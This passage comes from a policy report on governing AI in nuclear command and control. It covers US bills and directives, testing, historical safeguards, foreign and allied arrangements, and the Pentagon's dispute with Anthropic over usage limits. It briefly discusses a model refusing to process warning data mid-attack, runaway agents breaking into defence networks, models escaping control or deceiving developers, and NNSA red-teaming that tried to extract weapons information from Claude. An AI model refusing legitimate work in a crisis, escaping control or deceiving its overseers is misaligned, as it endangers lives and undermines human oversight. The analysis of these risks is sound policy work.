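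The section does not prohibit any system, make any official responsible, or require a test or a report. If the Pentagon installed unreliable AI in a warning centre, it might violate the policy, but it would be hard to identify a legal duty it had broken. Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the provision, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the section ensures final authorisation stays firmly under human control. That description is stronger than the text. A member of Congress could still use the section to ask the Pentagon how it protects the three safeguards.

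### Attempts at a binding ban

In 2023 Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck proposed the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act. The bill, which did not become law, would have barred federal money for any autonomous system that launches a nuclear weapon, or selects or engages targets for a launch, without meaningful human control. A spending ban is strong because it applies to every official who handles the money. A president would also find it harder to reject as interference with his command of the armed forces, since the Constitution gives Congress control of spending.

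The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025, contains a spending limit of this type, though for another purpose. Under a provision of the U.S. Code, *Appropriate scoping of artificial intelligence research within the administration*, the agency that builds and maintains American warheads may spend its AI money only on nuclear security missions. The act appears to contain no comparable rule for NC3, and Liang (2026) mentions none among the act's nuclear provisions in *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight*. The act did give the Nuclear Weapons Council, a group of senior officials, the power to review the armed services' plans and budgets annually, and it strengthened a new post that oversees nuclear policy. The council or the holder of that post could take up AI without a new law.

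The same act requires a policy framework for governing advanced military AI, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary*. A steering committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027. LawAI points out that the steering committee has no dedicated staff or budget and might meet only three or four times before then.

Several senators tried again in 2026. Elissa Slotkin's bill, the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, would prohibit the use of AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons. Her office argues in its *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) that people should make some military decisions however well AI performs. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, would also forbid AI to select nuclear targets. That ban would affect war planning years before any crisis, and it conflicts with section 1638, in which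 Congress welcomed AI that makes planning more efficient and reduces collateral damage. A planner who used software to find a target farther from a city might break Gillibrand's rule.

The proposal with the best prospects is narrower. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee added to its draft defence act for fiscal 2027 a ban on using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The ban does not cover targeting. Read literally, it would also allow AI warnings that no one has checked, strike options written by AI, and probably software that passes launch authority to a surviving crew, because in each case a person still decides to launch.

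Other parts of the Senate draft might do more for nuclear safety than the ban. The draft would create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in military AI. It would also order the Pentagon to assess whether using AI erodes essential military skills, which warning officers would need when the software fails.

The House passed a different version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. It includes a programme for reporting AI incidents across the department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Liang writes that the House committee mostly deferred to the Pentagon on autonomous weapons. The Senate had not begun debating its own draft by 22 July because a vote to start had failed by 50 to 46. Negotiators were still working on a final act in November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair'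 Reform*. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the act's future uncertain.

If the ban fails this year, it could well return. The Democrats won both chambers in November, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) expects Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill behind the Senate's AI provisions, to chair the Armed Services Committee from January. The committee's Republican majority had already accepted the language, so the ban doesn't depend on one party.

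### The directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, the source of the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. The directive excludes cyber weapons. It governs weapons that select and engage targets, so it does not cover software that interprets radar data or drafts strike options. Although it is the Pentagon's best-known rule on military AI, it is therefore a poor substitute for a rule on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

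The Pentagon last updated the directive in January 2023. On 5 June 2026 Trump ordered the department to rewrite it, and it is unclear whether the new version is finished. The Senate draft would put the existing review process into law and define human judgement more precisely. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. A later secretary could not abolish these requirements by signing a new directive.

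Procurement policy has made the content of the law more important. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, ordered the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. If the department removes suppliers' restrictions, only the law and its own policies will limit how it uses the models. Section 1638 adds very little to those legal limits because it is worded with "should", which is not binding.

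### Testing and certification

Nuclear weapons already have to meet unusually strict safety standards. Since 1968, American designers have had to keep the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident such as a fire. Engineers could not confirm such low probabilities by testing weapons, so they designed components whose failures they could predict. A "strong link" blocks the electrical signal that would set off the weapon. The signal also has to pass through a "weak link", which stops working at a lower temperature than the strong link. In a fire, the weapon should therefore become unable to detonate before the strong link fails.

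Testers can't make such a physical argument for machine-learning software, so they have to rely much more on trials. If a warning model makes no errors in 3,000 independent trials, they can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about one in a thousand. To show a rate below one in a million, they would need about three million error-free trials. The result would still hold only for events like those in the trials, and engineers might have to repeat the trials after updating the model.

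The practical alternative is to certify the system around the model. Engineers could let the model label a radar track but prevent it from deleting the track or changing the original reading. They could then check, line by line, the simple software that enforces this limit, as they have long done with software for nuclear weapons. A wrong label could still mislead an officer, but the original radar data would remain available to check it against.

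Gillibrand's bill contains the most detailed approval process. Before the department used a "high-consequence" AI system, an official at least as senior as an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to confirm in writing that it had met certain conditions. These include realistic tests, documented limitations, fallback procedures, records that investigators can use and training for operators. The department would then have to notify the armed services committees 15 days before the first use or, in extraordinary circumstances, within 48 hours after it.

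This process is less certain to cover warning software. The bill's definition of "high-consequence" mentions any use relating to NC3, but the only nuclear uses on the list of categories that the secretary must designate are target selection and launch, which the bill bans anyway. Warning software would probably have to qualify under a general category for systems whose failure risks death, strategic surprise or "major mission failure". Adding NC3 to the list would remove the doubt. It would also make the bill mostly a rule about approval rather than prohibition, which fits an analyst's remark, quoted in Responsible Statecraft, that it is misleading to say the bill would "prohibit" the military's use of AI.

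The Senate draft gives much of the testing work to the Pentagon's office for operational testing, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds. The testing rules would have little effect unless Congress restored the money.

Congress also depends on reports. In the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, the subcommittee on strategic forces proposed requiring a report on nuclear forces and their command system every four years instead of every two. The report would no longer have to explain how the government plans to "enhance the safety, security, and reliability" of the arsenal, only how it plans to "sustain and modernize" it. AI changes so quickly that a model could enter the command system and become obsolete before Congress received the next report.

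### Locks, codes and second officers

Governments have acted alone before to make nuclear weapons safer. In 1960 members of Congress visited NATO bases in Europe and found American bombs loaded on allied aircraft, in some cases with a single American sentry to stop an unauthorised take-off. Weapons laboratories had a solution, the permissive action link, which is a switch inside the weapon that keeps it from arming until someone enters the right code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these links for American weapons assigned to NATO forces in Europe.

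Many officers disliked the idea because a code might not arrive in wartime, or the switch might jam, and either would threaten the "always" half of the "always/never" requirement. Three things made the links easier to accept in Europe. The laboratories could show that the switch barely affected a weapon's reliability. Congress was worried enough that the alternative might have been to withdraw weapons from allied bases. Commanders could send locked weapons to scattered units early in a crisis with less fear of losing control of them.

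The armed forces resisted such locks for longer where those advantages were missing. American bombers carried weapons without them until the 1970s, and missile submarines had no comparable coded control until 1997, because the Navy feared that a submarine might never receive the code. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, said that the Air Force had set a launch code for its land-based missiles to eight zeros so that entering the code could not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. Britain's air force protected its last nuclear bombs, retired in 1998, with little more than a key like one for a bicycle lock.

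The two-person rule met less resistance. It requires at least two authorised people, each able to recognise a wrong action by the other, whenever anyone works with a nuclear weapon or launches a missile. The rule needs more staff but no new technology, and it delays a crew by only seconds. One reluctant officer cannot block a launch, because several crews control the same missiles. Commanders could therefore guard against a rogue officer and still count on the launch.

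Neither safeguard would stop a war that began with a false warning. If a president believed a mistaken AI assessment and ordered a strike, the codes would be correct and both officers would be following procedure when they turned their keys. But the history suggests that armed forces would accept an AI safeguard in which one officer at a warning centre reads the software's assessment while another studies the raw sensor data, and neither sees the other's conclusion until both have reported. This would add little delay, and the centre could keep working if the AI failed, which commanders want for their own reasons. Having two officers read the same AI summary would technically satisfy a two-person rule but add much less protection.

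### Who could enforce a pledge elsewhere

In the other nuclear-armed states, the leader who makes a pledge is usually the only person who could enforce it. Less is publicly known about their rules than about American ones.

| State | Domestic machinery on nuclear command or military AI | Who could enforce a pledge |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | A 2022 defence AI strategy, and a Ministry of Defence rulebook of 2024 on dependable AI | The prime minister; Parliament can question ministers and withhold money |
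| France | Decrees on control of the nuclear forces, an inspector of nuclear weapons and a defence ethics committee | The president, to whom the inspector reports; parliament votes the budget |
| China | Military regulations, mostly secret | The Central Military Commission under Xi Jinping |
| Russia | Presidential decrees on nuclear deterrence, and a Defence Ministry directorate that guards warheads | The president |
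| India | A nuclear command authority, and a defence framework for trustworthy AI | The prime minister, who chairs the authority's political council |
| Pakistan | A 2010 law on its command authority, and a military secretariat that manages the arsenal | Formally the authority under the prime minister; in practice, largely the army |

Britain and France have free parliaments and a press that could expose a broken promise. But neither parliament takes part in a launch decision, and British courts have refused to judge how the government deploys its forces. The British rulebook requires each part of the ministry to have a senior officer responsible for its use of AI. A parliamentary committee could question these officers, although their answers about nuclear systems would probably be secret.

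France's inspector of nuclear weapons is an interesting model because the post is independent of the commanders who operate the forces. If the president told the inspector to check that officers could still see unprocessed sensor data, the check would not depend on the word of the people who installed the software. However, the inspector could not hold the president to that requirement.

In China and Russia, nobody outside the leadership can hold the government to its promises, so those promises depend on the leader's continued interest. A strict hierarchy can also apply a rule quickly if the leader wants it. Xi Jinping can order the Chinese armed forces to keep AI out of launch decisions, and no company or legislature could resist him. But he could reverse the order just as easily, and outsiders might not find out.

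India's defence framework for AI sets out principles of reliability, safety and transparency. Ballawar sees it as an attempt to put human control into practice, and adds that too much automation would undermine India's nuclear doctrine, which relies on deliberate political decisions and no first use. However, the framework covers defence AI in general and is not a specific rule on warning data or launch orders.

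Pakistan, unusually, has a statute for its nuclear command authority. The government also says it uses coded locks and requires two or three people to act together. A constitutional amendment in November 2025 created a commander of strategic forces, whom the prime minister appoints from the army on the army chief's recommendation. The army would therefore supply both the people who adopt AI and most of those who could object to it.

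The United States is the exception in this group, because Congress can pass a law against the president's wishes if it has enough votes to override a veto. A law could also outlast the president who signed it. But Congress cannot monitor a warning centre daily, and a court might well decline to hear a case about one. In practice, Congress would have to enforce the law through its control of funding, testimony under oath and officials willing to report a breach.

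### What allies can ask for

Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey host American nuclear bombs, and some of their pilots would drop them in a war. The United States keeps the codes. NATO members except France discuss nuclear policy in the Nuclear Planning Group, and South Korea has had a separate consultative group with the United States since 2023. In these meetings, allies could ask where the United States uses AI in the warning and planning systems their survival depends on, and whether it still follows its 2022 policy of keeping a human in the loop at every critical step.

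Some allies have more direct leverage because they host sensors. The radar at Fylingdales in England and another in Greenland watch for missiles, and a station at Pine Gap in Australia relays data from American early-warning satellites. A host could ask for notice before AI starts processing data from its territory, and for a copy of the raw data. Britain's air force runs Fylingdales, so the British government could also insist that its own officers check the software's output. The United States could grant these requests without discussing its launch procedures.

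Allies could refuse to renew a base agreement or to buy the aircraft that carry American nuclear bombs, but they are unlikely to do so over software, because they fear losing American protection more than they fear a fault in American AI. They would do better to argue from their own interest in reliable warning than to make threats. An ally can say it needs to know how a warning was produced before it puts its own forces on alert.

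### Why civilian AI law stops short

The European Union's AI Act sets strict duties for risky uses of AI, including documentation, human oversight and accuracy. It exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, whether governments or private companies use them. The EU's treaties leave national security to each member state, and the act's preamble calls international law the more suitable framework for military AI. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI also excludes national defence.

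The exclusion depends on how a system is used rather than on its technology. If a French company sells a language model to banks and hospitals, the act covers those sales. It does not cover a copy that the armed forces adapt solely to summarise missile warnings, although an error there could do far more harm than one in a bank. If the same product is on sale for both civilian and military purposes, the company has to meet the civilian rules, so a ministry may benefit indirectly from the company's tests, though these would not show how the model handles a faulty radar.

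A government can apply similar duties inside its defence ministry, using inspectors who have security clearance, which is roughly what Gillibrand's approval process would do in the United States. Simply deleting the exclusion would be a poor remedy, because civilian regulators lack the clearance to examine a nuclear command system and public documentation could help an attacker. France, the only nuclear-armed member of the EU, would also never have agreed to it.

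### Is self-interest enough?

A sceptic could reply that most of these rules are unnecessary. Every nuclear-armed state wants warnings that are true and weapons that work only when its leader orders them, and an accidental nuclear war would be a disaster for the state that started it. Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that Pentagon officials were puzzled when he proposed in 2021 to rule out AI in nuclear decisions, which supports this view. Nuclear forces are also slow to adopt new technology. The US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in one of its nuclear messaging systems until 2019.

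A government's self-interest seems to be a good protection against the crudest danger, a machine that launches nuclear weapons on its own in peacetime. It is less dependable when a government fears losing its weapons unless it acts quickly, because the government may then rationally prefer a fast system that makes more mistakes.

In an example with invented numbers, a government is choosing between careful and fast warning software. In a surprise attack, it would have a 50% chance of losing its land-based missiles with the careful software and a 10% chance with the fast software. But the fast software would raise the yearly risk of launching on a false alarm from one in a million to one in 10,000.

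| Yearly chance of a surprise attack, as the government sees it | Reduction in the risk of losing the missiles | Increase in the risk of accidental war | The fast software looks better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.4 percentage points | about 0.01 points | accidental war is less than about 40 times as bad as losing the missiles |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.004 points | about 0.01 points | losing the missiles is more than about 2.5 times as bad as accidental war |

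A government that became more afraid of its rival could thus choose the fast software even if it dreaded an accident as much as before. Its fear might also be mistaken. And it would count mainly its own losses, although an accidental war would also kill people in the rival state and in countries that had no say in the choice. The rival might notice the faster system and speed up its own, which would make the first government's fear more reasonable. Both could end up in more danger even though each acted in its own interest.

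Speed matters much less to a government whose weapons would survive an attack. It gains little from faster warning, and a false alarm is just as dangerous, so it has good reason to choose careful warning software over faster software. This argument works well for Britain and France, which rely mainly on submarines. It also works for the United States as a whole, because its submarines could retaliate even if every silo were destroyed.

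Congress has urged the Pentagon to be careful with AI in nuclear command, but American law still keeps presidents under pressure to decide quickly. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the country to deploy at least 400 operational land-based missiles indefinitely, and their fixed silos are the main reason a president might have to decide within minutes whether to launch. A president could reduce that pressure without a new law by directing the military to stop planning to launch those missiles on warning of an attack, and to rely on the submarines if the silos were destroyed.

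## What AI developers can refuse, build and report

A nuclear-armed government can write rules for its own command system, but it may have to buy the AI from a private company. Anthropic's model Claude is the best-documented example, because a lawsuit put many of the details on record. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024 and a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Staff used it through Amazon, which had built secure data centres for classified work, and Palantir, a defence software company that offered Claude inside its own systems, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026). An analyst could therefore use Claude every day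 without dealing with Anthropic. The known uses include intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyberwarfare, but not nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

A developer has most influence before delivery, when it trains and tests the model and negotiates the contract. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful requests and sometimes intervene, but Claude Gov, the government version, only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. Anthropic's usage policy for the military is purely contractual, so the company cannot enforce it by technical means, and it does not directly see how the military uses the model. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had also built its limits into its models. Training may well make Claude Gov reluctant to do certain tasks, but it is much less precise than a technical block on a forbidden use.

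### Building a weapon and advising in a crisis

A model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, or it could advise or act for a government that already has nuclear weapons. Software can screen for the first use because building a bomb takes specialised information, and requests for that information can be flagged. The second use is harder to detect from the request alone. In a crisis the user would be an authorised officer, and a request for three ways to respond to a missile launch contains no secret information and could also come from a student.

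| Where a developer can act | Help with building a weapon | Use in a nuclear crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of use and contracts | It can close a user's account | It can forbid a use but may not see a breach |
| Technical safeguards | Software can flag or block requests | Blocking a request could itself be dangerous during an attack |
| Evaluation before release | Weapons specialists can try to extract secrets | Researchers can run simulated crises, which resemble real ones only loosely |
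| Incident reporting | It can report a suspicious user | It depends on the military to tell it what went wrong |

Most company safeguards address the first problem. Anthropic built the best-known one with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for American warheads. It is a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories. NNSA specialists had been trying since April 2024 to get dangerous information out of Claude, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish conversations about making weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The list's secrecy level was low enough for the company's staff to use it.

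Anthropic could not share users' conversations and the NNSA could not share classified information, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300. The NNSA checked the results, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process. Anthropic reports that in the preliminary test the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

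Those three figures are consistent only if about 73% of the prompts were harmful. That leaves about 80 harmless prompts out of 300, and a classifier that raises no false alarms on 80 prompts could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 4%. Harmful conversations are much rarer in real use. If one nuclear conversation in 1,000 were harmful and the false-alarm rate were 1%, the classifier would raise about ten false alarms for every correct one.

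The classifier raised some false alarms once Anthropic began running it on a share of real conversations. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged harmless discussions of them. A second program, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic employees who did not know it was running. Anthropic has given no error rates for real conversations, and at the end of October 2026 its account still contained only the preliminary figures from 2025.

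Even a perfect safeguard against helping people build nuclear weapons would not help with advice in a crisis, because an officer who asked whether to disperse bombers would not be asking how to build a weapon. The closest equivalent for crisis advice would be for developers to test models before release on a standard set of simulated crises, like the one Jensen and colleagues used, and give military customers the results.

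### The dispute over Claude

In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to add Anthropic's Claude to its general AI platform. It told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible.

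Neither restriction mentions nuclear command. The first would presumably bar a model from launching missiles by itself, but it would not stop one from drafting strike options for a president.

The Pentagon replied that it could not plan operations around a supplier's exceptions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said the law and Pentagon policy already barred the uses Anthropic feared, according to PPC Land.

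Michael also raised a hypothetical missile attack on the United States. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) places the exchange in early December and describes the weapons as hypersonic missiles. A Washington Post story reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer places it in January and describes an intercontinental ballistic missile. In both, officials claimed that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that the Pentagon could contact the company. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said every contract it had proposed allowed missile defence. SecurityWeek reported that Michael later gave the example of having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile.

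He had a fair point about speed, since nobody could call a supplier or examine each target carefully in 90 seconds. But the scenario was about shooting down a missile, which is very different from launching a nuclear weapon in return. The two sides had no known disagreement about the decision to launch. A senior defence official told the Post that the department still required a human in the loop and was not considering any policy to hand that decision to AI.

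On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to allow all lawful uses of Claude. He threatened otherwise to declare the company a supply-chain risk, or to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused and said the two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the later appeal ruling, says that Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and that three days later the department ordered staff to remove its products within 180 days.

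### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misused one of the two laws. While the restrictions were in force, the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The judge said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

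On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Hegseth's decision under the second law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the first law is about adversaries, while the second covers risks from "any person". The majority held that a supplier could be a risk without intending harm. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI safety.

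The D.C. Circuit majority thought it reasonable to fear that Claude would refuse to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. That agency appears to be the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had helped to fix the problem. The example is therefore weak evidence about Claude Gov. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment.

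The general worry is harder to dismiss, because training affects what a model will refuse and no developer can list every refusal in advance. If a model in a warning centre refused to process radar data eight minutes into an attack, the refusal would be dangerous even if the developer had meant well. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the second law required malicious intent too.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, the California injunction blocks the broader ban, but the Pentagon can still keep Claude out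 of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business. It still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller company might not have survived the same exclusion.

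### Terms other developers accepted

Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had made the same demand of four leading developers. By late February, officials said that Google, OpenAI and xAI had agreed to allow use for "all lawful purposes" in unclassified work, and that xAI had also signed a deal for classified systems.

In July OpenAI said that its Pentagon contracts ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The first two closely resemble the limits that led the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic. It is unclear why the Pentagon would accept them from OpenAI, but they may only repeat what law and policy already require.

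| Developer | Limits on military use, as reported | AI launches a weapon by itself | AI advises a leader who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans | Probably forbidden | Allowed |
| OpenAI | No mass domestic surveillance, direction of autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Google | Any lawful purpose, for unclassified work | Depends on the law | Depends on the law |
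| xAI | Any lawful purpose for unclassified work, and a separate classified deal | Depends on the law | Depends on the law |

None of these terms limits how much a model may influence the person who decides. Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative told the Post that the extent of this influence was the real question.

### Who should set the limits

The main argument for company limits is that developers know how their models fail. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from understanding "how these particular models behave". A developer that sets such limits isn't taking command of the military, just as an engine maker isn't when it states a maximum safe temperature. Another argument is that the law may allow too much. Section 1638 isn't binding, so "any lawful use" might include letting AI decide on a nuclear launch if a president dropped the present policy.

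The argument for letting elected governments set the limits is that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Companies also must please investors and can change their terms. Armed forces that bought from four companies might have to follow four sets of rules, and a supplier that could withdraw its consent during a war would have power that voters had not given it.

Technical knowledge supports Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons better than its limit on surveillance, which is largely a judgement about what the law should forbid. The weapons limit would lose that support if models became reliable enough. But democratic authority doesn't require a government to punish a company for refusing the government's terms, since the government can buy elsewhere. The rule in this dispute also came from Hegseth's January memorandum, not from Congress. Lawfare, a legal publication that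 Albergotti cites, argued that Congress should set such terms rather than leave a secretary and a chief executive to negotiate them.

In nuclear command, the most important thing about a limit on AI use is when it takes effect. A contract can keep a model out of a launch system from the start, which gives the government time to find another supplier. A model that is already part of a warning system should not be able to refuse during an attack.

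### If another model can take its place

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had "many other vendors" who had never raised such concerns. If each of four suppliers had an 80% chance of refusing a particular use, and they decided independently, the chance that all four refused would be only 41%. Even a unanimous refusal might not prevent that use, because anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. A government could run one on its own computers without the developer's consent. Someone trying to build a bomb could do the same, without a classifier screening their requests.

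A refusal can still delay a project and make it more expensive, especially if the replacement is worse. It may also influence other companies. Fortune (2026) reported that employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in an open letter. OpenAI published similar limits about four months later, though the letter may not have been the reason. But if a careful developer withdrew, the armed forces might buy a model that its maker had tested less thoroughly.

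Refusal therefore seems most worthwhile for a few uses a company considers indefensible, such as launching nuclear weapons without human approval. For warning and planning software, a developer can probably do more good by publishing its tests, because officers could also run them on a competitor's model.

### Repairs, reports and the White House accord

Developers can also help protect the networks that nuclear forces depend on. Organisations that tried Anthropic's cybersecurity model reported at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). At the consulting firm Booz Allen, one analyst used the model to review eight working systems in 12 days, a job that had previously taken a larger team months. Anthropic has not said how serious the vulnerabilities were or how many have been repaired.

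A newer version became available to vetted US public-sector security teams around the start of December. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic seems to keep the new version out of the department's own networks, which include most of NC3.

A developer can report a runaway agent to its government, but the developer would depend on the military to tell it about failures inside a classified network. A contract could require the military to send descriptions of those failures with the secrets removed, much as the NNSA did with its list of warning signs. Under a June 2026 order that Newsday describes, developers can also voluntarily submit models for federal vetting for up to a month before release.

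On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and none of the reported terms is specific to nuclear weapons. An auditor could still help guard against weapon-building by checking Anthropic's figures for its nuclear classifier, but auditing a developer would reveal little about how a military headquarters uses that developer's model.

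## What states, provinces and cities can do

National governments control defence and foreign affairs almost everywhere. The US Constitution largely keeps states out of both, Canada's provinces have no defence powers, and the Scotland Act 1998 reserves defence to the UK Parliament. Governors, provincial premiers and mayors therefore cannot set rules for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

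Greenland and the Belgian regions come closest to being exceptions. Greenland, a self-governing part of the Kingdom of Denmark, hosts an American missile-warning radar. In 2004 the United States agreed to consult Denmark and Greenland's government before making significant changes to its military operations or facilities on the island. Greenland could argue that letting AI process the radar's data would be such a change, but the agreement would not let it veto the change. Belgium's regions license most arms exports, so a regional minister could refuse to let a local company sell military AI software to a foreign army.

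Elsewhere, subnational governments have to rely on ordinary powers. They regulate companies, warn residents of danger, manage ports and lobby their national governments.

### Three state laws on AI developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for companies that train the most powerful AI models. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, officially the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, the Springfield Business Journal reported.

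The heaviest duties fall on developers that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk", summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report serious incidents to the state.

California and Illinois define catastrophic risk in nearly the same words, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user. New York's definition also names nuclear weapons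 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Excludes lawful federal activity | Yes | Apparently, since lawyers describe its definition as the same as California's | Yes |
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with safety plans and annual audits from 2028 |
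| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* makes the comparison with California, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the Illinois starting date. California and Illinois also require developers to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident puts lives in imminent danger.

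These laws exclude lawful federal activity, so they do not cover American nuclear command. If the Pentagon lawfully used a language model to draft strike options, neither California nor Illinois would require the developer to assess the risk. California's law also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a federal contract, so the Pentagon could in effect cancel a state duty by writing a conflicting term into its contract with the developer.

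The definition could cover a developer that sold planning software to another country's nuclear forces, if the "release" of a weapon is read to include permission to fire it. Legislators probably had gases and germs in mind when they wrote "release", but armed forces use "nuclear release" to mean permission to fire. The definition excludes only lawful activity of the US federal government, so the exclusion would not cover foreign forces.

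The laws are more useful against dangers from outside the command system. They cover help with building a bomb, which some developers already screen for, and runaway AI agents. If a developer could foresee its agent breaking into a missile-warning network and possibly causing mass casualties, the developer would have to include that in its risk assessment.

It is less certain that a developer would have to report such a break-in. In California and Illinois, an incident must be reported if a loss of control or theft of the model causes death or injury, if a catastrophic risk causes harm, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that collected passwords in a radar network and then left might meet none of these conditions. The states could close the gap by requiring reports of near misses that involve defence networks or other critical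 systems.

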